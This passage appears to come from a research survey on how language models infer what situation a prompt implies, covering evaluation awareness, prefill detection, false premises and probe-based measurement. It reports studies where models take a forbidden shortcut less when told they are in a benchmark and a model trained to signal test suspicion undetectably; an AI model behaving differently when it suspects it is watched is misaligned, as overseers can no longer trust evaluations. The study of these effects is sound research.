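These results are preliminary and cover only one family of models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a companion post by the same Google DeepMind team, attributes most of Gemini's safety-related traits to pre-training combined with SFT, but does not extend this to other families. Models outside the Gemini family also doubt dates. A reader of the Google DeepMind study ran a quick test and found that Google's open Gemma models doubted dates only slightly more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B.

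The four trained versions of Gemini 3 Flash shared a base model and training prompts, but whether they doubted the date depended on who had written the training responses. A chat model's doubt is therefore weak evidence of what its base model would infer from the same document. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model begins to give a stable answer about the year only after pre-training, which also supports this conclusion.

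The experiment does not show that the base model would treat a document from 2026 as genuine. Training on the Olmo responses might have suppressed existing doubts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's doubts may have come from pre-training. A more direct test would give the base model the beginning of a 2026 document and compare its continuations with real news, fiction and prompts.

### Recognizing a test and wrongly suspecting one

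Gemini's suspicion that real news was a test is a false alarm. Most research on evaluation awareness measures how well models recognize real tests. In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests and which from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best AUROC in that study as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. The AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

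Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models, most of them newer, and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. Needham and colleagues had asked every model the same five questions, but questions that work well for one model can work poorly for another. Li and colleagues therefore chose up to five questions for each model, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

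A high AUROC does not rule out frequent false alarms, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gave every test a 90% chance of being a test and every real conversation a 60% chance would have a perfect AUROC, but it would still judge every real conversation to be probably a test. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues used two questions to have six models judge whether real coding sessions were tests. On average, the models labeled sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as tests 41% of the time, sessions with GPT models 53% of the time and sessions with Gemini models 60% of the time.

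Some of this suspicion came from the style of the replies. The researchers cut the sessions down to the user's first message and one reply. The average score was 0.72 with GPT-5.4's original replies, but 0.41 when each judging model wrote its own replies to the same messages. The users' requests were the same in both cases, so whether those requests were real can't explain the difference.

Asking a model whether a conversation is a test may also make it more likely to conclude that it is, so these figures probably overstate how often models mistake real conversations for tests without being asked. Even much lower rates would matter, because real conversations vastly outnumber tests. If a model flags 90% of tests and 40% of real conversations as tests, and one conversation in 1,000 is a test, only about one in 450 of its flags would be correct. If it flagged only 1% of real conversations,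 more than nine in ten flags would still be wrong.

Models can also disagree about what counts as evidence. In one test transcript, the user asks for a spreadsheet on a business's profits and warns that someone will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 judged the task practical because real work includes reviews too. It was wrong about this transcript, but the same reasoning would have kept it from mistaking the request for a test if a real client had sent it.

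The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't do yet, so a well-informed model given such a job could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. If hardly any real user could have sent the request, a tester probably did, which is the same inference as with a sufficiently strong chess game.

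Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't fully convince it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose system prompt said they were in real use still gave a 15–55% probability that they were being tested. With an empty system prompt, the probability was about as high or higher. The models were right to suspect a test, since they were in an experiment, but a model in real use might also doubt the same statement when it is true.

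### Whether larger models recognize more tests

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recognition of tests grows with model size as a power law, so each doubling of size multiplies the measure by a constant factor. The study measured recognition in the internal activity, not the answers, of 15 chat models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer of each model, the researchers used 203 pairs of prompts to find the average difference in internal activity between test and real-use contexts. They then checked how well this difference, called a probe, separated 400 other prompts into tests and real requests.

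The study left the Qwen models out of its main analysis because their results were anomalous. It linked the anomaly to reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions. Part of the anomaly was that their recognition did not increase with model size. Leaving out a family that contradicts the trend makes the trend look more general than it is, unless there is separate evidence that its results are invalid.

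In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) looked for such evidence and found none. Qwen models were no better than other models at completing the benchmark's questions from memory, and its wording was less predictable to them than that of similar questions. Manek then applied the same kind of probe to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and also asked each model directly whether the 400 prompts came from tests.

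| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
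| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

Neither measure rises steadily with model size, and in Gemma 2 both decline. The smallest Llama model has the best probe result of all, but its answers were close to chance, and only 60% of them were usable. A probe can find information that a model does not use, so a good probe result is weak evidence that the model suspects anything.

The depth at which the probe worked best did change with size in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. It was near the last layer in most of the smaller models and in the first few layers in the largest Qwen models. Manek suggests that larger models may pick up the general character of a prompt early on, but cautions that the early layers of small models could also contain this information in a form that a linear probe misses.

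Manek did not test the same models as the earlier study, which included five sizes of the newer Gemma 3. Manek's results therefore refute a universal power law, but some model families may still follow one. The results also cover only models with up to 32 billion parameters. Li and colleagues tested much larger commercial models and found that the newest from each company recognized tests best, but those models differ in training as well as size.

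### Models of late 2026

Evaluation awareness has continued to increase in newer models. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. In November, Anthropic published figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 from an automated audit in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity and a judge scores each transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model treated the situation as a test in 43% of transcripts, and that the readings of its internal activity connected this to a specific choice it made. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 32–36%.

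These transcripts all came from tests, so the 43% doesn't measure false alarms. The article's main criticism is that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured such a change in Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model. The task offered a forbidden shortcut, which Fable 5.2 took in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

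The line also reveals what the benchmark measures, and that may be what matters. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) examines agents that run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models only that they were in a test did not significantly change their behavior. Telling them the test's purpose improved their behavior when the stated purpose was correct and worsened it when the purpose was wrong.

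The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose, so a model can correctly recognize a test and still misjudge its purpose. The same may apply to unusual prompts in general. Recognizing that a prompt is a test only partly explains it, and the right response also depends on what is being tested. A 2026 document calls for an ordinary summary if the test is of reading comprehension, but for doubt if it is of gullibility.

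### Text inserted into a model's own turns

Researchers sometimes write part of a chat model's reply and have the model continue it, a technique called prefilling. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice. They started with 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text supporting one answer and later asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier text.

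Claude Opus 4.5 recognized inserted text that opposed its usual preference in 9–35% of cases, depending on where the researchers had put it. It never disowned text it had written. It often returned to its usual answer without reporting that any of the text was foreign. Mismatched style mainly affected whether models said the text was not theirs, while a mismatched preference mainly affected whether they went back to their own answer. A model can therefore depart from a prompt without having inferred that someone tampered with the prompt.

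False alarms were more common in realistic settings. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the turns in a set of programming tasks, including most of its own successful work. Some other models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work, regardless of its source. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which earlier turns described seriously harmful actions, but Wang and colleagues had no genuine transcripts of this kind for comparison, so the model might simply have been rejecting the harmful content.

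When the researchers replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and asked 14 models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the change unprompted.

Base models may lack this kind of recognition. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had much lower entropy when reading its own responses than when reading other models' responses to the same questions. The base version showed almost no difference. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the effect was absent before post-training, appeared after supervised fine-tuning only for text in the assistant's turns, and spread to other text in the next training stage.

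Lower entropy is an indirect sign of recognition. G. and Lindsey found that chat models rely on a different internal mechanism when they explicitly report a prefill. A base model might still recognize from the style of its own output that *some* AI wrote it, as the early GPT-3.5 model may have done with its bland essay about the future.

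## Model size and the rejection of false premises

A model can depart from a prompt without recognizing anything wrong with it, and it can also recognize that a claim is false and go along with it anyway. Studies of false claims in prompts often run together four different responses:

- giving the false statement a low probability
- recognizing that it is false
- writing that it is false
- declining to reason from it

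Suppose a page reads "Sydney is the capital of Australia. The federal parliament meets in". A well-informed base model gives "Australia" a low probability after "Sydney is the capital of". After the full sentence, it may infer that the author is mistaken or is writing an alternative history. Either author would probably put the parliament in Sydney, so "Sydney" is the best prediction. A correction is less likely, because few authors correct themselves in the next sentence. The model can therefore predict well without rejecting the false premise, though the same continuation would usually be a mistake for a chat model.

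A model that assigns a statement a low probability hasn't necessarily detected a falsehood. For example, the newspaper's report that lottery ticket 297 had won was improbable but almost certainly true.

In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a model registers from what it writes. They gave eight chat models 300 false premises, such as that Elon Musk is president of Stanford University, both alone and within routine tasks, such as writing 50 words for a thesis without extra explanation. They then examined 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they stood alone but accepted within a task. A measure derived from the model's surprisal at the false words was closely correlated across the two settings (0.96), and the model's internal activity at those words was nearly identical.

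Chen and colleagues conclude that the model detects the error but does not adjust its word probabilities in response. Their data support the claim about probabilities, since the task did not make the false words much less surprising. The evidence that the model detects the error is weaker. The study compared the same false sentence in two settings, with no true sentence for contrast, so the similar activity may reflect only the identical words.

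*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gives better evidence that a model can have information about a false premise without using it. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B openly contested none of 120 questions with false premises. When instructed to challenge premises, it contested 74% of them, but also 57% of 120 sound questions, in one case denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. The researchers then used a probe to pick the 35% of questions that looked most suspect and gave the instruction only for those. The model contested 42% of the questions with false premises and 14% of the sound questions, compared with 26% and 20% when the questions were picked at random.

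### Wrong hints

*Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that larger models are harder to mislead. The study tested a smaller and a larger chat model from each of four families on multiple-choice questions with an added hint pointing to a wrong option, such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)". Averaged over the question sets, the larger model in each family lost a smaller share of its accuracy.

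A model could resist wrong hints simply by ignoring all hints. To check this, the researchers also gave correct hints, and in another test told the models to choose a wrong answer on purpose. These are the accuracies of the two Llama 3.1 models on four of the question sets:

| Questions | Parameters (billions) | No hint | Wrong hint | Correct hint | Told to answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
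| SciQ (school science) | 8 | 97% | 79% | 100% | 42% |
| SciQ (school science) | 70 | 97% | 93% | 100% | 26% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 8 | 68% | 14% | 100% | 43% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 70 | 82% | 58% | 99% | 18% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8 | 36% | 0% | 100% | 26% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 70 | 42% | 3% | 100% | 23% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 8 | 55% | 29% | 87% | 39% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 70 | 71% | 32% | 98% | 41% |

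A correct hint raises the larger model's GPQA score from 42% to 100%, so the model does use hints. It rejects wrong hints on SciQ, where it can nearly always answer correctly without a hint, but follows them on GPQA, where it usually can't. This is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule, by which a hint should count for more when the model has less knowledge about the question.

Larger models resist wrong hints better on average, but not on logic questions. On those, the larger Llama model lost 55% of its accuracy and the smaller one 47%, and the larger models in the other three families also lost more than the smaller ones. On a set of math questions, a wrong hint lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40% to zero.

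Samsami and colleagues also considered whether the larger models had memorized the test. They deleted the MMLU questions and left only the answer options. Most models still beat the 25% expected from guessing. A model whose training data had excluded the test did too, so scoring above chance without the questions doesn't prove memorization. This control provides little evidence about whether memorized answers help a model resist a hint, and the researchers don't entirely rule that out.

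A newer study, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), gave models hints that varied in how much they helped. It tested a series of base models called Delphi on school math problems and several families of chat models on harder ones. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and larger models were generally more accurate at every level. The result shows that larger base models can use good information in a prompt, but the study didn't test how they treat bad information.

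### Reversed labels

In other experiments, the right response is to go along with the prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each class in tasks such as classifying reviews as positive or negative, but reversed the labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative". They scored the next answer against the true label, so a model that had learned the reversed rule perfectly would score close to 0%, and one that ignored it would score as well as usual.

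OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, while smaller models' scores hardly changed and often stayed above 50%. The larger models followed the reversed labels more, even though they should have firmer knowledge of what "negative" means. Among Google's PaLM base models, the lowest score was 31%, but the versions further trained on instructions never followed the reversed labels more often than chance.

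The connection with size is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. With reversed labels, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 base model, which has about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance. Wei and colleagues count it among the "small" models for that reason, which makes the argument partly circular. Further training can also change the result at a given size. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels, although the training examples included no reversed labels.

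Small models still have trouble with this test. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their answers matched the reversed labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, which is about chance. The paper puts more weight on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so it would be zero for any model.

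*When Context Misleads* (2026) finds that larger Qwen3 base models learn better from ordinary examples but are generally less resistant to misleading context, mainly because of the examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues reported a similar result in 2023, but they treat following the prompt against prior knowledge as an ability, while the newer paper treats it as a weakness. The newer paper also tested leading chat models, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept to reality in only 13.56% of cases.

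### Popular myths

A larger model can also produce more falsehoods when nothing in the prompt is false. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues tested language models on questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best model overall was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at imitating their training data, which contain these misconceptions. Larger models did better on similarly worded trivia questions that didn't involve a misconception.

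The scoring helps weak models, because an empty answer counts as truthful. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose between true and false answers, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation. The choice of questions may also matter, because the researchers selected 437 of the 817 questions by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 model and dropping those it consistently got right.

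For a base model, then, even the first of the four responses depends on what people write. If people often answer a certain question with a falsehood, a good predictor gives that falsehood a *high* probability.

The trend reversed in the chat models Samsami and colleagues tested. Without any hint, the larger model in each of the four families did better on TruthfulQA. In the Llama 3.1 family, scores rose with size from 59% to 72%. The prompts listed the answer options, so this isn't an exact replication, but the result is a reason not to apply the 2021 finding to today's assistants.

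### Claims that stray further from the truth

Many AI products look up documents and put them in the model's prompt, and some of those documents are wrong. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) paired each of 1,294 questions with a document that answered it, then altered the document's answer by different amounts. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It answered 30 or 45 when the document gave those figures, but 20 when the document gave 3 or 300.

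Models generally adopted a document's claim less often the further it was from their own answer, and they relied more on the document when they were less confident in their own answers. When its own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o still took the document's answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. The study provides little evidence about the effect of size, since the companies don't publish the sizes of most of these models.

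Whether a model rejects a false claim also depends on how well the claim fits the surrounding text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies. Models kept to their own knowledge 47% of the time in the study that replaced one name in a passage with another. In the other study, which supplied fluent passages supporting a false answer, models followed the passages 96% of the time. A lone wrong name looks like a misprint, as "seven dimensions" would in an otherwise unchanged physics textbook. Similarly, *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) finds that models typically detect premises that contradict each other more easily than a single plausible falsehood.

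Chen and colleagues found large differences between types of claim. When the premises were embedded in a task, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 68% of those about software versions that don't exist, but only 28% of those that credited an achievement to the wrong person or work. The training cutoff may explain part of the gap. Training data can record that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the photoelectric effect and not for relativity, but it can't record whether a new version of a program has been released since the cutoff.

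### Current chat models

Comparisons between newer models don't show a simple relationship between size and the rejection of false premises. For *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 German questions that falsely assumed a politician had done something at a rival party's conference. One was whether the audience had applauded after a speech that never took place. GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 84% of its answers, Llama 3 8B in 16% and Mistral 7B in 2%. GPT-4o did better with unlikely activities such as karaoke (94%) than with likely ones such as speeches (74%), as ClashEval's results would suggest.

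GPT-4o is presumably the largest of the three, but it also had different training. The two small models are almost the same size, but one rejected six times as many assumptions as the other.

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) compared four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 110 questions with false premises. They counted how often each model gave a substantive answer while rating its confidence at 80 or more out of 100.

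| Model | Confident answers to false-premise questions |
|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% |
| Ministral 3B | 7% |

The rate varies almost tenfold even among models of nearly the same size. Some of the gap may come from how the models report confidence, since Apple's model reported a confidence of about 99 on nearly everything, and the count leaves out invented answers given with a confidence of 70. Apple's model also ran on a laptop under different settings from the others.

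The choice of questions can matter even more than the choice of model. Llama 3.1 8B contested none of the false premises in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* but corrected 96% of those that Chen and colleagues presented alone. Chen and colleagues used mostly obvious errors about well-known subjects and accepted implicit corrections, whereas *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* looked for explicit objections.

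Chen and colleagues found that several leading models accepted false premises embedded in a task more often than small models did. GPT-5.1 accepted 90% of the premises it had corrected when they stood alone, compared with 47% for Llama 3.1 8B and 46% for Qwen3.5-9B. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 31% and Qwen3.5-Plus 19%, so being a leading model doesn't cause acceptance. All these rates are high because a premise counted as accepted if the model accepted it in any one of up to ten versions of the task. In a separate test that combined all the elements of a task, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30% of the premises.

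Within one company's range, the more capable models may handle false premises better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of figures from Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview responded honestly to false premises 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. These models differ in training and age as well as size.

A model can also have a low rate of agreement with false premises without rejecting them. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five chat models a long document about an invented universe and asked questions such as whether a certain star is 500 thousand kilometers wide, when the document gives 412 thousand. The models had no prior knowledge of this universe, so the questions tested only reading. The models agreed with the false figure at most 8.3% of the time in any condition. But as the document approached the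 longest each model could handle, they increasingly declined to answer, which doesn't show that they recognized the figure as false. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 0% of the time with a 2,000-token document and 90% of the time with a 128,000-token one.

### The same claim as a hint and as a rule

Much of the conflict between these studies goes away if size improves two things: knowledge of the world, and the ability to work out what a text is asking for. Better knowledge helps a model reject an error, and better reading helps it accept a stipulation. Consider two prompts containing the same false claim:

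| As a hint | As a rule |
|---|---|
| "Where does Australia's federal parliament meet? A. Canberra. B. Sydney. (Hint: Sydney is the capital of Australia.)" | "In this exercise, Sydney is the capital of Australia, and parliament meets in the capital. Where does it meet? A. Canberra. B. Sydney." |

The right answer is Canberra on the left and Sydney on the right. Suppose a chat model treats hints as correct nine times in ten, and gives Canberra a 99% probability before reading the hint for Sydney. The hint is nine times as likely if Sydney is correct, so the odds in favor of Canberra fall from 99:1 to 11:1, and the model should still give Canberra 92%. A model that starts at only 60% should end at 14%.

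The rule isn't evidence about the real Australia, so more information about Canberra is no reason to reject it. A model that interprets the prompt correctly will answer Sydney, however confident it is in the facts. A weaker model might answer Canberra because the name usually appears in text with "Australia" and "parliament". It might also answer Sydney only because the prompt mentions it, which would be right by accident. Testing both prompts would reveal this, because repeating the city named in the prompt gives the wrong answer to the hint.

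Samsami and colleagues come closest to running such a pair. On MMLU, the larger Llama model was better than the smaller one both at resisting wrong hints and at giving wrong answers on request. The Phi and Mistral families show both trends on average. The larger Gemma model resisted hints better but was no better at giving wrong answers on request, so the two abilities don't always improve together.

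Wording can change how much a single model relies on a document rather than its own knowledge. GPT-4 followed a document less often when Wu and colleagues told it to use its own judgment as well than when they told it to adhere strictly to the document. *Task Matters* (2025) argues that the effect of a conflict between the two sources depends on what the task requires. If the task is to extract a name from a passage, the correct answer is the name the passage gives, even if the passage is factually wrong.

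A model can also accept a false premise without treating it as a rule. Chen and colleagues increased the pressure in six steps, starting from a bare request for 50 words. GPT-5.1 fully accepted 10% of the premises at first, 61% when the user said they were writing a research paper and didn't need the basics verified, and 90% when the user demanded facts without caveats. The user still wants a text about the real world, so accepting the premise is a failure to correct an error. The rate dropped to 38% when the user told the model to ignore safety guidelines and not to question the premise. The researchers suggest that this wording triggers refusals learned in safety training. If so, insisting that a model treat a premise as binding may make the model less likely to accept it.

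### What base models add

A base model predicts the answer that appears in the document, which changes the calculation for the hint. On a quiz sheet, a hint and the printed answer usually come from the same person. If they agree 999 times in 1,000, even a model that would otherwise be 99% sure of Canberra should give it only about 9% after a wrong hint. A larger base model may have learned this regularity better, in which case it would follow the wrong hint more often, with no loss of knowledge.

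Only four of these studies test base models of different sizes: Wei and colleagues on reversed labels, Lin and colleagues on myths, *When Context Misleads*, and *Hinted Scaling Laws*. In the first three, larger base models were generally more likely to follow the prompt or repeat common falsehoods, and the fourth used helpful hints. Larger models were better at resisting false claims only in tests of chat models, whose further training rewards helpful and accurate replies.

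When a base model goes along with a strange premise, its output may not show what it inferred from that premise, so the result is less encouraging for conditioning than it first appears. If every label in a prompt is reversed, a model that infers a new rule for the exercise gets the same score as one that infers a careless annotator. Similarly, "Sydney" is the likely next word whether the model infers that the author is a novelist or is bad at geography.

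## Measuring which world a model has inferred

Many inferred worlds could lead to the same longer continuation, just as many could lead to the single word "Sydney". As in Xie and colleagues' theory of in-context learning, a predictor averages over the possible explanations of the prompt. A researcher wants to know the weight of each explanation, but the model's output reflects only the average. A continuation is evidence about the inferred world only if some worlds make it more probable than others.

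Claims of success are especially weak evidence of what a model expects to be true. When GPT-3.5 wrote the introduction to a report presenting "a full solution" to AI alignment, it wrote what almost any author of such a report would, whether honest, mistaken or joking. Finding out which of these the model has inferred requires a passage that they would write differently, such as an account of what happened when somebody tried the method.

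### Sorting many continuations

One approach is to generate hundreds of continuations, have people or another language model sort them by the kind of world they imply, and count how many fall into each group. Each token has to be sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, because always taking the most probable token would hide the less likely worlds.

In the earlier calculation for the alignment headline, a true report had a probability of 5.6%. At that rate, 500 continuations would include 28 true reports, give or take about five. If none of the 500 implies a particular world, that world's share is probably below 0.6% but could still be 0.1%.

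Sorting errors can distort the result more than chance does. If the sorter misses 5% of the true reports and mistakes 5% of the other continuations for true reports, the measured share of true reports rises from 5.6% to 10%. The method's main failure is that no sorter can tell a true report from a story that imitates one perfectly.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* used a similar method to score whether a chat model believed a scenario. The testers had a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 do simulated work as "Claude Internal", a research assistant inside Anthropic, while another model played the users and made up the results of Claude's actions. A language model then read the transcripts and judged whether Claude seemed to believe it was doing real internal research at Anthropic, to be unsure, or to disbelieve it.

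Claude rarely challenged the scenario outright. It was generally more suspicious when the research was meant to change or monitor Claude itself. "Unsure" often meant that Claude had raised the possibility of a test without concluding that it was in one.

The testers also counted every mention of a possible test. Opus 4.5 mentioned one in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often mentioned a test and later reasoned confidently as if the work were real, so these figures don't measure how often they believed they were being tested.

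The scores depend on what the model writes, so a model that doubts the scenario without saying so looks the same as one that believes it. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the testers couldn't see its reasoning. The model running the scenario could also go back and try again when Claude became suspicious. This makes Claude look more trusting in the final version of a conversation, so the study also reports averages over all versions.

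### Asking about the date, author or source

A researcher can also add the start of a sentence, such as "This article was written by", and compare the probabilities of different endings. Some endings are common after any article, so the researcher should also measure their probabilities after an ordinary one. If "an AI" is twenty times as probable after the strange page as after the ordinary article, while "a journalist" is no more probable, the page has probably changed the model's estimate of the author. The researcher can use "First published in" and "Filed under" to test the model's estimates of the date and the kind of source in the same way.

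The question becomes part of the text the model conditions on, so asking it can change the inference being measured, as may have happened when GPT-3.5 named "an AI writer" as the author of its essay. Suppose one in ten AI-written articles ends with a line about its author, but only one in 1,000 human-written articles does. Adding such a line multiplies the odds of an AI author by 100, so a model that gave an AI author a 1% probability would now give it about 50%.

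Questions to chat models have a similar effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate at which they mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Opus 4.6 may have recognized more tests without saying so, or it may have worked out that they were tests only when asked.

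### A tag that gives nothing away

Hubinger and colleagues describe a way to test which world a model has inferred without hinting at the answer. They credit the idea to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. Developers would insert a block of metadata at random points in the training documents. Each block would contain a special token followed by the document's web address and date in random order.

After training, a researcher could stop at any point in a text, add the opening token and read the model's probabilities for the address and date, then delete the tag and let the text continue. Because the tags are placed at random in training, they are equally common in every kind of document, so adding one doesn't change the relative odds of different explanations. The address and date also appear in random order, so the researcher can read the probabilities for either one without first filling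 in the other.

For a page dated April 2050, for example, the researcher could take a reading after the headline, the date and each paragraph. If the model gives 2050 a probability of 2% and spreads most of the rest over the years before its cutoff, it is treating the printed date as false. If it also favors the addresses of fiction sites, it is probably treating the page as a story.

The tag can also help test whether the model's stated belief is the one that drives its predictions. For a consistent predictor,

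P(next sentence | text) = sum over tags of P(tag | text) × P(next sentence | text, tag)

Suppose the model gives a 90% probability that a text came from a parody site and a 10% probability that it came from a newspaper. The next sentence is a joke 30% of the time when the text has the parody site's tag, and never when it has the newspaper's. Without a tag, the next sentence should be a joke 27% of the time. If it is a joke only 2% of the time, the model's predictions don't match the probabilities it gave for the text's origin, just as a chat model's verb tenses may not match the year it gives.

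The readout works only on a model trained with such tags, and it covers only what the tags record. An accurate report and a hoax published on the same site on the same day have the same address and date, so the tags can't distinguish them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest also tagging text known to come from AI models, which might show when a model is predicting another model. They leave open how much the predicted tags would reveal about what a model infers it is predicting, and how training on human feedback would change the tags.

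### Linear probes

A probe reads the model's activations (its internal activity) without adding any text, and scores them along the direction that separates two sets of example texts.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes in this way from contexts that implied testing and contexts that implied real use. In one pair, both versions ask whether the model knows it is being evaluated, but the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers had 480 probes to choose from, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. They compared the best probes with random directions and with simple rules based on the prompt's length. For a base model, one could build the probes from known news reports and known short stories instead.

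A probe may detect something that only correlates with the property it is meant to measure. Stories contain more dialogue than news reports, for example, so a "fiction" probe might detect quotation marks. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined this problem in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B by varying a prompt's format separately from its context. It concludes that a probe's accuracy may reflect the layout of benchmark questions rather than the model recognizing that it is being tested.

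Probes are hard to check because researchers rarely know what a model has recognized in a given prompt. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case where they would know. They trained the chat model Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it, using ten probes and two other kinds of tool, but none could do so reliably.

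This is a reason to be cautious about such readings, but the sign is an imperfect measure of recognition. When the system prompt identified the model as one of the invented models, and so told it which rule to follow, the sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU questions. In scenarios testing whether models misbehave as agents, the sign appeared in only 0.4% of answers, even when the system prompt also stated that this was an evaluation. A tool could therefore detect recognition correctly and still fail to predict the sign. The researchers had also built the tools on the original model, and the extra training may have changed how the model represents a test.

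### Turning activations into words

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer free-form questions about another model's activations. A researcher could give an oracle the activations from a strange page and ask whether the author is a novelist. But an oracle can miss information that is in the activations, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle can also make up a plausible answer based on the question itself.

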